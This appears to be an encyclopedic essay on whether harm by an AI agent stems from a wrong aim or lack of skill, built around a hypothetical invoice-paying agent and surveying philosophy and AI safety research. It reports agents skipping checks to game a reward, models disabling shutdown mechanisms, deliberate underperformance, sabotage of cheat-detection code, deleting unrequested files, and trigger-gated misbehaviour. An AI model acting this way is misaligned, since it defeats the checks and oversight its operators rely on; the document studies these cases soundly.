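# Responsibility for an AI system's aims and for its effectiveness

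## Aims, effectiveness and the kinds of responsibility

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system does harm, responsibility might fall on the developer that trained it, the deployer that put it to work, the user who gave it the task or, more controversially, the system itself. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have all written about how to choose among them. Much seems to depend on whether the system pursued the wrong aim or pursued the right one badly. People treat a nurse who gives a wrong dose on purpose very differently from one who gives it by mistake, even when the damage is the same. It is less obvious whether this distinction carries over to software.

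In a hypothetical case, a company gives its supplier invoices to an AI agent, a program that takes actions by itself, which here are opening documents, consulting records and sending payments. The company instructs the agent to pay genuine invoices and, before each payment, to check the records to confirm that the company ordered and received the goods. The case can continue in four ways that are worth distinguishing.

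In the *misread invoice*, the agent aims to pay only genuine invoices, and it does the check, but it misreads a decimal point. It pays $10,000 on a bill for $1,000.00, so the company overpays by $9,000.

In the *skipped check*, the developer rewarded the agent during training for clearing the queue of unpaid invoices. The agent now approves invoices without looking at the records. One of these invoices is for goods that nobody delivered, and in this case the company loses $9,000 by paying it.

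In the *blocked attempt*, the same agent has the same tendency, but the company's payment system refuses any payment without a record of the check. The agent tries to pay, and the system stops the payment.

In the *undetectable forgery*, the agent does everything right, but another $9,000 is lost because a criminal has forged the invoice and its supporting records so well that no one could have detected the fraud.

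An aim is whatever a system's behaviour works to bring about, whatever its source. Having an aim doesn't imply that the system feels a desire. Skill is the capacity to achieve an aim. Effectiveness is how reliably the system achieves its aim in practice, which depends on both its skill and its circumstances. The agent that misreads the invoice has a good aim but too little skill with decimals. The agent that skips the check may be very skilled. It could be highly effective if the aim is to empty the queue, but it is a poor invoice clerk if the aim is to pay only what the company owes. A claim that a system is effective is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the aim.

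Luck is the part of an outcome that neither the aim nor the skill accounts for. In the forgery case, for example, neither a better aim nor any amount of extra skill would have saved the money. The forgery also hardly affects the agent's effectiveness, which is judged over many invoices, because one freak forgery among ten thousand barely changes the success rate. In the blocked attempt, the agent's luck was good. It was luck only from the agent's side, though, because the payment system that blocked the attempt was a product of the company's foresight.

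Philosophers discuss the same structure under the name of moral luck, which a person has when things outside her control affect how others may judge her morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes an assassin whose bullet hits a passing bird, so that the victim lives. One view is that he is less blameworthy than an assassin who succeeds, because he has not killed anybody. The opposing view is that he has less to be blamed for but deserves just as much blame, since his motives and intentions were the same. On the second view, if willingness is what counts, a person who would kill under favourable circumstances but never meets them seems to be as bad as both assassins, and a great many people whom everyone considers blameless might be in that position. The equivalent for the invoice agent is a copy that has the same tendency to skip the check but that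 the company happens never to switch on.

### Cleverness and the good will

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle separates the skill of achieving a goal, which he calls cleverness, from the choice of the goal itself. Cleverness deserves praise if the goal is noble, but if the goal is bad it is, in W. D. Ross's translation, "mere smartness". In Aristotle's account, moral virtue makes a person aim at the right goal, and practical wisdom makes them take the right means to it.

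Aristotle also noticed that a clever bad man will get what he sets out to get, so in one sense he has deliberated correctly, yet what he has got for himself is a great evil. Aristotle therefore distinguishes deliberating well relative to a particular end from deliberating well without qualification. Effectiveness is relative to an end in the same way. Aristotle also recognizes that a person can reach the right result through a false step in reasoning. The agent that skips the check does this whenever an invoice is genuine, as most in its queue are.

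Aristotle says that in an art, a person who errs willingly is preferable to one who errs unwillingly, but that the reverse is true in practical wisdom and the virtues. Presumably this is because a sculptor who spoils a statue on purpose has shown no lack of skill, whereas someone who does wrong on purpose has shown a flaw in his character. The misread decimal is therefore a worse failure than the skipped check by the standard of the art, but a lesser one by the standard of character, if an invoice agent has anything like a character.

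Aristotle treats cleverness as independent of a person's aims, but he doesn't treat practical wisdom that way. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, and he thinks it also requires being good, because wickedness makes people mistaken about the ends from which their reasoning starts. He also thinks that good dispositions without reason do harm, much as a strong body that moves without sight stumbles badly.

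Kant separates the two more sharply in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (also known as the *Groundwork*). He holds that only a good will is good without qualification. Intelligence, judgement and courage are desirable in many respects, but they can become extremely bad if the will that uses them is not good. A good will would keep its whole value even if misfortune or meagre natural gifts prevented it from achieving anything, provided that the person had used every means in their power and not merely wished for the result.

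That condition matters in the case of the misread invoice. If the agent could easily have compared its reading of the total with the price on the purchase order but did not, the overpayment looks less like a lack of skill and more like negligence, which in law is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. It is not clear that carelessness is wholly a matter of either aims or skill.

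Kant is also harder than Aristotle on the capable wrongdoer. Aristotle only withholds praise from a clever man whose aim is bad, while Kant thinks that a villain's coolness makes him far more dangerous, and more abominable in our eyes, than he would be without it. The point about danger applies easily to machines, since an agent that tends to skip the check will do more damage the better it is at finding ways round the payment system. Calling the agent more abominable as well would presuppose that it is someone who can be abhorred.

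Kant's shopkeeper charges everyone a fixed price, so that even a child can buy from him safely. His customers get honest service, but he gives it because honesty is good for business, and nobody could tell this from his prices. Likewise, an agent that does the check only because the payment system refuses to pay otherwise would leave the same records as an agent whose aim is to pay genuine invoices. The two would start to behave differently if somebody switched off the payment system's control.

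### Where a trained system's aims come from

An AI agent gets most of its aims from training, whereas people get theirs from upbringing, habit and choice. The trained system, or model, is a very large collection of adjustable numbers that turn an input (such as an invoice and an instruction) into an output (a payment). At first the numbers are more or less random and the output is useless. A training program scores the output, works out which small changes to the numbers would have raised the score, makes those changes, and repeats this an enormous number of times. For the language models behind most current agents, the first stage scores the model on predicting the next fragment of text in a vast collection of documents, which gives it much of its ability to read and calculate. In later stages the developer sets the model tasks and rewards success, and whatever the model did before a reward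 becomes more likely the next time.

This procedure does not separate changes in the agent's aims from changes in its skills. Suppose the reward rises with the number of invoices the agent clears in an hour. Some of the resulting changes make it faster at reading badly scanned totals, which is an improvement in skill. Others make it more inclined to approve an invoice without opening the delivery record, because that is also faster, and this looks like a change in its aims. The same reward produced both changes, and both are stored in the same numbers, so a developer cannot open the model and find a line of code that states the aim.

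As a result, "the agent's goal" can mean three things. The training objective is the measure the developer chooses to reward in training. The instructed goal is what a deployer or user tells the system to do. The learned aim is what the trained system tends to pursue. In the skipped-check case, the training objective was a cleared queue, and the instructed goal was to pay genuine invoices after checking them. The learned aim followed the training objective, and the company's instruction came too late to change it.

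The learned aim can also match neither of the other two. Suppose the developer had been more careful and rewarded only correct payments, but every false invoice in the training data happened to come from an unfamiliar supplier. The model might then learn to approve any invoice with a familiar name on it. It would score perfectly in training, but it would also pay false invoices from familiar suppliers, which nobody had rewarded or told it to do. An aim can also be bad when all three agree. A company that wants to hide money could train an agent to pay fictitious invoices, instruct it to pay them, and get an agent that aims to pay them.

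### Kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" is at least as ambiguous as "goal". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses, which *Hart on Responsibility*, a critical study of his scheme, lists as role-responsibility, causal responsibility, liability-responsibility and capacity-responsibility. Hart illustrated them with a drunken sea captain. The captain is responsible for his ship in the role sense because looking after it is his job. He may be causally responsible for its loss, as a storm may be. A court may hold him liable and make him pay. A doctor may find that he was responsible for his actions in the capacity sense, meaning that his mind was working properly. In *Responsibility without consciousness*, Lacey (2015) divides this last sense into two capacities at the core of Hart's argument, the capacity to grasp the considerations that bear on an action and the capacity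 to direct one's own behaviour.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding of these, and it does not imply moral responsibility. A small child can cause a disaster without being morally responsible for it, as can an adult who flips a switch with no reason to expect an explosion. Most accounts of moral responsibility therefore require more than causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists the usual conditions: a causal connection between the person and the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and the freedom to choose what to do. Complex machines make all three conditions harder to meet, and some philosophers fear a responsibility gap, in which blame seems due for a harm but no one meets the conditions for it.

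Moral responsibility may come in more than one kind. The philosopher Susan Wolf objected to theories on which people are responsible for whatever flows from their "real self", because a traumatic childhood might have formed that self. Gary Watson replied that there were two different questions to answer. As Levy summarizes them in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, a person is responsible in the sense of attributability if her action expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. She is responsible in the sense of accountability if it is fair to sanction her for it. Whether sanctions are fair can depend on considerations that don't affect attributability. For example, a cruel act can fully express a man's cruel character, but his upbringing may have made decency so hard for him to learn that others should moderate their blame.

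David Shoemaker, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), put a third kind, answerability, between these two. Someone is answerable for an action if other people can ask what reasons they took to justify it, and can assess those reasons. In one of Shoemaker's examples, George gives his wife Martha carnations every anniversary, although she dislikes them and has dropped hints for years, and she is quietly disappointed in him. In another, George has had several affairs, and Martha attacks him with a golf club. Shoemaker thinks that she holds him answerable in the first case and accountable in the second. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, ties attributability to an agent's character, answerability to his judgement and accountability to his regard for others, and someone can be responsible in one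 of these senses but not the others.

Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, rejects the division and argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She says George is answerable in both stories because his conduct in each reflects his judgements about what matters, and the stories differ in how serious his failure was. She then changes the first story so that Martha loses her temper over the carnations. George and his conduct are unchanged, so Martha's reaction can hardly have moved him from one kind of responsibility to another. Smith also thinks that mere attributability is too broad a criterion for responsibility. Obsessive-compulsive disorder explains much of what a sufferer does, yet most people would not hold him responsible for the disorder. Her test is whether it makes sense to demand a justification. It makes no sense to demand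 one for a person's height, heartbeat or intelligence, so nobody is morally responsible for those. But it often makes sense to demand one for what people forget or fail to notice, since what someone overlooks can reveal what she thinks important.

Smith may well be right about people, in whom attributability, answerability and accountability usually occur together. With an AI system it seems safer to consider each separately, because one might be present without the others. An act is attributable to an agent if it expresses something that is the agent's own. The agent is answerable if anyone can properly demand its reasons, and accountable if anyone can properly blame it, sanction it or make it repair the harm. In *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, Tigard (2021) draws on Shoemaker's theory to discuss machines, and holds that they are still too unlike people to be candidates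 for the same sorts of responsibility.

The four versions of the invoice case raise doubts about different kinds of responsibility. In the misread invoice, the causation is clear but attributability is doubtful. The agent's aim was sound, so it is hard to see what the $10,000 payment expressed about the agent, unless a habit of not double-checking counts as the agent's own. Answerability is also doubtful, because "Why did you read it as ten thousand?" sounds like a request for an explanation, while Smith's test requires a justification.

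The skipped check is a stronger case for attributability, since the approvals came from what the agent tends to pursue. But training produced that tendency, which makes Wolf's worry about the traumatic childhood more acute, because an aim may not be the agent's own if it came from a developer's choice of reward. Answerability depends on whether the agent acts on reasons and can report them. For accountability, it is unclear what blaming or sanctioning an invoice agent would involve, or which of the people around it should be held accountable instead.

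In the case of the blocked attempt, no one is causally responsible for a loss, because there was no loss. The questions about attributability and answerability are the same as for the skipped check. But it becomes uncertain whether anyone is accountable for an attempt that caused no loss, which is the same dispute as in the case of the assassin and the bird.

In the case of the undetectable forgery, the agent bears almost no responsibility beyond the causal kind, since it did send the money. Neither the agent nor anyone at the company or the developer could have known better, so none of them meets the knowledge condition and only the forger is to blame. If the forger can't be found, the open question about accountability concerns repair, namely whether someone who did nothing wrong should still make good the $9,000 or the company should bear the loss.

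## Telling a wrong aim from a lack of skill

In the company's accounts, the misread invoice and the skipped check each appear as a wrong payment that cost $9,000, so the accounts don't show which part of the agent failed. People who monitor AI agents have the same difficulty. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents in which AI systems seem to have worked against their users, considers a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent may have had an aim that conflicted with the user's, or it may have misunderstood or lost track of the instructions. The study's automated classifier labels uncertain cases as ordinary errors, but the boundary between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals is still "inherently blurred".

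*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) counts an agent's action as misaligned if the agent picks the wrong tool, or picks the right tool but fills in the wrong details, as in a money transfer that does not match the user's request. By this definition, the misread decimal and the skipped check are both misalignment. The definition is reasonable for a safeguard that has to stop bad payments before they go out, since it can do that without identifying the cause. Deciding whether a bad payment came from a wrong aim or a lack of skill requires a finer distinction.

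### One policy, many explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that observing behaviour is not enough to tell a wrong aim from a lack of skill. The paper concerns inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which a machine observes what people do and infers what they want. Most of these methods assume that people act optimally apart from random slips. Real people have systematic biases, so the machine has to infer both what a person wants and how well the person pursues it.

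The proof needs three ingredients. A policy, written π, is a full account of what an agent does in every situation. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number, and stands for what the agent wants. A planner p takes a reward function and turns it into a policy. All the agent's rationality, ignorance and bias belong to the planner, so R corresponds roughly to the aim and p to the skill. A planner and a reward function together explain the agent's behaviour if

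p(R) = π.

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner outputs π when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function it receives and always outputs π. An observer who knows the policy perfectly therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Suppose the invoice agent can either check the records for each invoice or skip the check, and it always skips. At least three explanations fit this behavior.

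| Explanation | What the agent values | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, and values speed | skip = 1, check = 0 | takes the action with the highest value | skips |
| Perfectly perverse, and values checking | skip = 0, check = 1 | takes the action with the lowest value | skips |
| Acts by rote, and values nothing | skip = 0, check = 0 | skips whatever the values are | skips |

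A charitable manager would probably first suppose that the agent wants to pay only genuine invoices but badly underestimates how many are false, and so treats checking as a waste of time. That would be a failure of judgement, and hence of skill, and it would explain the behaviour as well as a wrong aim would.

Watching the agent for longer would not resolve the ambiguity, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume from the start that the observer can already predict everything the agent will do. The ambiguity can also do harm. Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with machines that infer what people want and then act on it. They cite an earlier theorem that, whatever such a machine does, there is some reward function by which its conduct is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

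Preferring the simplest explanation that fits does not rule out the perverse agent, absurd as it is. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the policy, so any pair that explains the policy must contain all the information in it, and no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. Each of the three explanations in the table is little more than the policy with a short instruction added, so all three are among the simplest possible.

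We also cannot use simplicity to rule out the perverse explanation, in which the agent values the opposite of checking. If we take any sensible explanation, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner seek the lowest reward instead of the highest, the two reversals cancel out. The behaviour is the same, and the program is hardly any longer.

A preference for short explanations may even count against the ones people find reasonable. An explanation of a person's choices by ordinary desires and biases has to specify how strong each bias is and where it occurs, which makes it longer. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the whole argument depends on a reasonable choice of programming language,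 since someone could contrive a language in which any given explanation is short. The argument is also about humans. A sensible explanation of an invoice agent with one narrow job might be quite short, although the problem of the reversed signs would remain.

Yet people regularly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and compare the problem with Hume's argument that no statement of what ought to be follows from statements of what is. One such assumption would be that a system which does many complicated things well is not systematically choosing the worst option by its own standards. This rules out the perverse agent, but it does not decide between the agent that values speed and the one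 that underestimates fraud. Two investigators with different assumptions could disagree about those without either being wrong about the agent's behaviour.

Results that look more optimistic usually depend on an assumption of this sort. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports almost perfect success in inferring agents' motivations from how they moved through a simulated environment, but less than 50% success in inferring their belief systems. To score such inferences, somebody has to know the right answers beforehand, and the investigator of a real incident does not. Bellot, Richens and Everitt show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) that even if an internal model of the world guides an agent's behaviour, there is a limit to how well anyone can predict from past behaviour what it will do in a new environment. This limit applies to the company if it wants to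 know what its agent would do once somebody switches off the payment system's control.

### Looking inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to show how other evidence can help. Alice has a full house and would lose only if Bob held one unlikely pair of cards, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls, and two exactly opposite aims could explain it. She may want the money, and have reasoned from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing, and have reasoned from his confidence that he will probably win.

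Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head would see the difference. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Reading the procedure shows the difference only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" is in fact her estimate of it, and neither a brain nor a trained model comes with reliable labels. Researchers try to supply the labels for an AI system with probes, which are small programs trained to read a particular fact from the model's internal numbers.

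In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined probes with behavioural tests. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI, walk to a goal square on a grid with walls. They used five grid sizes and six wall densities, with ten grids for each combination, and the model attempted each grid ten times. Its share of optimal moves fell as the grids became larger and more densely walled, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. One would expect these results from an agent with the right aim and limited skill.

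In another version, Arghal and colleagues placed a key that opened nothing on the grid. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and the key lay on one of them, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. It isn't clear whether the model had a minor second aim of collecting keys or was confused about what the key was for.

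The probes found a rough internal map of the grid, including the positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This is relevant to telling a wrong aim from a lack of skill, because if an agent's moves make sense given a mistaken map, the error is in the map and we don't need to assume that the agent had a different goal. The equivalent test for the invoice agent would be whether it registers that an invoice is unverified when it approves the payment. However, a probe can show that the information is present without showing that the agent uses it.

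### Changing the task and the incentives

A cheaper test is to find out what the agent can do when the neglected step is its whole job. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define a model's goal-directedness as its propensity to use its resources and capabilities for the goal it has received. They calculate it as

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of capabilities − random score).

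In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. It can measure the blocks only inexactly, but as often as it likes. The researchers separately test how accurately the model estimates a block's height, then simulate how tall its towers would be if it used that ability fully. If towers would average 15 cm with random choice and 17 cm with full use of the ability, a model whose towers average 16 cm has a goal-directedness of 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring ability allows.

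Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and found that most did not fully use their capabilities even on these modest tasks. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger job. Motivational prompts helped only somewhat. This closely resembles the skipped check. If an agent reliably catches false invoices when checking is its only job, but misses them when it also has to pay invoices, it has an ability that it isn't using. The agent that misread the decimal might score close to 1, if it was reading as well as it could.

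A low score does not prove that an agent has the wrong aim. Combining several subtasks may be a separate skill that no test of the individual subtasks would measure. Even if the agent is holding back, one cannot tell from the score what it is aiming at instead.

Other researchers change the instructions or the incentives and see whether the misconduct changes too. Some AI agents working on maths problems disabled the mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* re-examined this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown took priority, it stopped resisting. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists this case among several with innocent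 explanations, and adds that Gemini often treats a test as a puzzle that calls for unconventional methods, or as a simulation without consequences.

Some cases are harder to settle. *Why did my model do that?* attributed deliberate underperformance by the models R1 and o3 almost entirely to confusion about what the user wanted. A critic strongly disagreed about o3, citing more detailed experiments that also examined how sensitive the model was to consequences.

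*How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a much larger study by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), varied both kinds of factor together. It examined what the institute calls unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions that violate norms or the intentions of the people in the situation. The researchers built 11 test environments and ran more than 600,000 evaluations on 23 models, switching 12 factors on and off at random. They classed six factors as strategic because these changed what an agent with its own aims would gain, for example by putting its goals in conflict with its operators' or by threatening its continued operation. The other six were non-strategic, such as the date in the scenario or an explicit instruction not to do anything humans would disapprove of.

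Strategic factors explained roughly half of the changes in behaviour overall, and between 30% and 70% for many individual models. A conflict of goals raised the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of about 1.5. The researchers take this as partial support for the view that models act as if they had goals at odds with their users'. They acknowledge that the even split is somewhat arbitrary, because a different choice of factors might have given a different split. They also don't know why a conflict of goals has this effect. It might give the model a motive for deleting a message, or it might only draw the model's attention to the possibility.

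*Model Incrimination*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, sets out a procedure for investigating a single model. The researcher first reads the model's written reasoning, which isn't always faithful but is a good source of hypotheses, and then tests each hypothesis by altering the environment. Nobody knows the true reason for the model's action, so the standard of evidence is agreement between independent experiments. In one case, experiments on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that takes shortcuts, indicated that it has a real disposition towards actions that need less effort. The researchers found no evidence that the model believed its shortcuts went against the user's wishes, but they could not rule out other reasons for finding none.

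The company could investigate its own agent by varying its instructions and working conditions. If the agent starts checking once its instructions say that checking matters more than speed, it had probably misunderstood the job. If it checks when the queue contains one invoice but skips the check when there are a thousand, it is probably trading accuracy for speed. If it skips the check even when the records open instantly and nothing else is waiting, habit becomes a more likely explanation. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that such tests easily go wrong because several motives can produce the same action. It recommends that researchers first rule out ambiguity, conflicting instructions and confusion.

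Strictly speaking, the theorem still applies to these experiments, because an agent's response to a new instruction or a longer queue is also behaviour, and a sufficiently odd planner could account for all of it. The experiments are persuasive because most people are willing to assume that the agent does not act against its own aims and that it roughly understands its instructions. The training record and the model's internal workings provide a different kind of evidence. If the developer rewarded a cleared queue, the agent is far more likely to be aiming for speed than to value checking and always act against that aim.

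### Consistent and scattered errors

The pattern of errors over many runs might be more informative than any single payment. An agent with a wrong aim should presumably go wrong in the same way each time, while an agent that lacks skill might go wrong in all directions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They put the same question to a model many times and divided its error into two parts:

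error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around their average. Statisticians usually measure bias and variance across many models with different training runs, but here the model stays the same and the variation comes from the randomness in its answers and from the examples that accompany the question. The researchers call variance's share of the total error its error-incoherence. They associate bias with consistently pursuing a wrong goal, and variance with a "hot mess", a system whose failures do not serve any goal.

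The arithmetic is easiest to follow with squared error on a question with four options. Each answer is written as four numbers, 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and its error is the sum of the squared differences from the correct answer. A right answer has an error of 0 and a wrong one has an error of 2.

| Behaviour over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
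| Always chooses the same wrong option | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses evenly among all four options | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Right in 8 runs out of 10, otherwise always the same wrong option | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Right in 8 runs out of 10, errors spread evenly over the three wrong options | 0.4 | 0.053 | 0.347 | 0.87 |

Suppose that one of the wrong options sends the money to a fraudster. An agent that chooses it in two runs out of ten, and is otherwise correct, has an error-incoherence of 0.80. An agent that errs equally often but at random has 0.87. If a model errs in a fraction q of its runs, its error-incoherence is 1 − q when the error is always the same and 1 − 2q/3 when the errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. At one error in a hundred, the values are 0.990 and 0.993, so rare misconduct that always takes the same form can look almost exactly like noise.

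Behavior that looks random might not be. An agent could pay a fraudster only when something in the input suggests that nobody is watching. An analyst who pooled those runs with all the others would record this regular habit as variance. Lack of skill can also look like a wrong aim. An agent that misreads every decimal point in the same way has an error-incoherence of 0, because its errors are consistent.

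The experiments used reasoning models from the summer of 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired software, and responded to questions about safety, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives. Hägele and colleagues generally collected at least 30 samples for each question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they used ten different sets of accompanying examples and took three samples with each. The main results for multiple-choice questions use the distance between probability distributions instead of squared error, which gave similar results.

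The clearest finding was that error-incoherence rose as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although their accuracy was about the same.

The effect of a model's size was less clear. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and, if anything, less consistent errors on the hardest. The researchers also trained models of various sizes to imitate a simple optimization procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the models apparently learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it steadily.

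Averaging many answers to the same question reduced the variance, as theory predicts. This helps little with irreversible actions like payments, because an agent cannot make several attempts and average them.

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They don't extend this reassurance to badly chosen training objectives. They divide bias into the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developer intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks. In the skipped-check case, the second gap is nearly the whole problem, because the agent does exactly what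 the developer rewarded.

Critics objected to the word "incoherence" because it suggests muddled thinking or an inability to stick to a plan, while the measure only captures how errors vary between runs. They pointed out that the measure is a ratio, so a model could have a very high error-incoherence and still almost never fail. An expert player who deliberately randomizes, as the best strategy in some games requires, would also look incoherent. Bias from inability also differs from bias from a wrong aim, and in the optimization experiment the small models' bias was plainly inability. On the comparison of longer and shorter attempts, another critic suggested that longer reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible, which would be a property of the questions and not of the models.

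The authors accepted some of this. They revised their summary to refer to incoherence in errors and stated explicitly that the measure is separate from how often a model fails. In the current version, they describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and acknowledge that the method needs a well-defined correct answer, which limits what it can reveal about hidden aims. They kept their position on the larger question. One author argued that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments, and that a hidden aim would show up as bias because the model would reliably bring about a particular unwanted outcome. The table suggests that a hidden aim would show up as bias only if the model acted on it often.

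### Whether aims and skill vary independently

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that a more skilful system need not have better aims. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so an extremely intelligent system could care only about making paperclips. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means, which is close to what Aristotle called cleverness. Aristotle's claim that practical wisdom requires goodness does not contradict the thesis, because practical wisdom involves more than skill.

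Bostrom allowed for exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a system that could modify itself and wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It does not imply that training produces them all equally often, or that a developer can change one without affecting the other.

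Early evidence that training can produce a skilled agent with the wrong aim came from simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in a game where the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Its skill had carried over to the new levels, but its aim was something other than the coin. This is goal misgeneralization, and the invoice agent that learns to trust familiar suppliers is another case.

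Google DeepMind (2022) extended the worry to much more capable systems. It contrasted a model that does what its designers intend with one that has an undesired goal but knows its designers would penalize it for revealing that goal. Both would behave identically during training, so even a flawless training objective could produce either.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is sceptical that the games justify such a large fear. In another of these games, an agent that earned points for opening chests learned to hoard keys instead. Any current language model can explain why that is a mistake, and the paper argues that no known case of goal misgeneralization comes close to the catastrophic kind. The examples are indeed mild, and many depend on very simple systems. But explaining the right goal is a skill, and having that skill does not by itself show that the model will pursue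 the goal.

Later experiments suggest that training a language model on one task can change its conduct far beyond that task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the answer contained a security flaw without mentioning it. Afterwards the model gave malicious or harmful answers to a selected set of ordinary questions about 20% of the time, sometimes declaring that AI should enslave humanity. The original model never gave such answers to those questions.

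A control experiment suggests that the training had not simply damaged the model. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security, training on the same kind of code did not produce the broader misconduct. So learning to write bad code was apparently not enough to cause it. The deciding factor seems to have been that the code would harm someone unaware of the flaw, which is closer to an aim than to a skill. In another variant, the model learned to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request, and it then misbehaved more broadly mostly when the trigger was present. A tester who did not know the trigger could easily have passed the model as safe.

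Some of the first models did lose skill as well. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) reports that only 67% of the answers from an earlier open model trained on insecure code were coherent. Training on other data, such as bad medical advice, produced models that gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while 99% of their answers remained coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters. These results are hard to attribute to general incompetence.

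In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the change inside the model. They identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to different characters, and found that one of them, a "toxic persona", most strongly influenced whether the model misbehaved. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. A developer can install this disposition with 6,000 examples and remove it with a few hundred, so it is much less settled than what people usually mean by a person's character.

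*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) reports the experiment closest to the case of the skipped check. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks from the company's real training environments, and the model then misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs. If the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still learned to cheat but mostly did not develop the wider misconduct. An invoice agent that learned from its rewards to skip checks might therefore have acquired other tendencies too, and whether it did could depend on how the developer had described the job.

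## Whether an AI system can answer for aims that others gave it

Suppose the company finds that its invoice agent skipped the check because it was trying to empty the queue. This would matter a great deal if the agent were a human clerk. Most employers would forgive a clerk who misread a decimal point, but few would keep one who had never cared whether the invoices were genuine.

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson explained this difference by what later writers call quality of will. People resent an injury largely because of the ill will or indifference it shows towards them. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (Altehenger, Menges and Schulte, 2024) gives the example of two women who each step on your foot. Abegail does it because somebody pushed her, and Babila does it because she wants to hurt you. Your foot hurts equally in both cases, but only Babila has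 shown you that she is cruel.

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder define the quality of a person's will by her intrinsic desires, meaning what she wants for its own sake. On their account, a person is blameworthy for an act if she does it because she has an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad, or because she lacks an intrinsic desire for something right or good. The account therefore covers indifference as well as malice, which matters for the invoice agent because it has no wish to cheat anybody.

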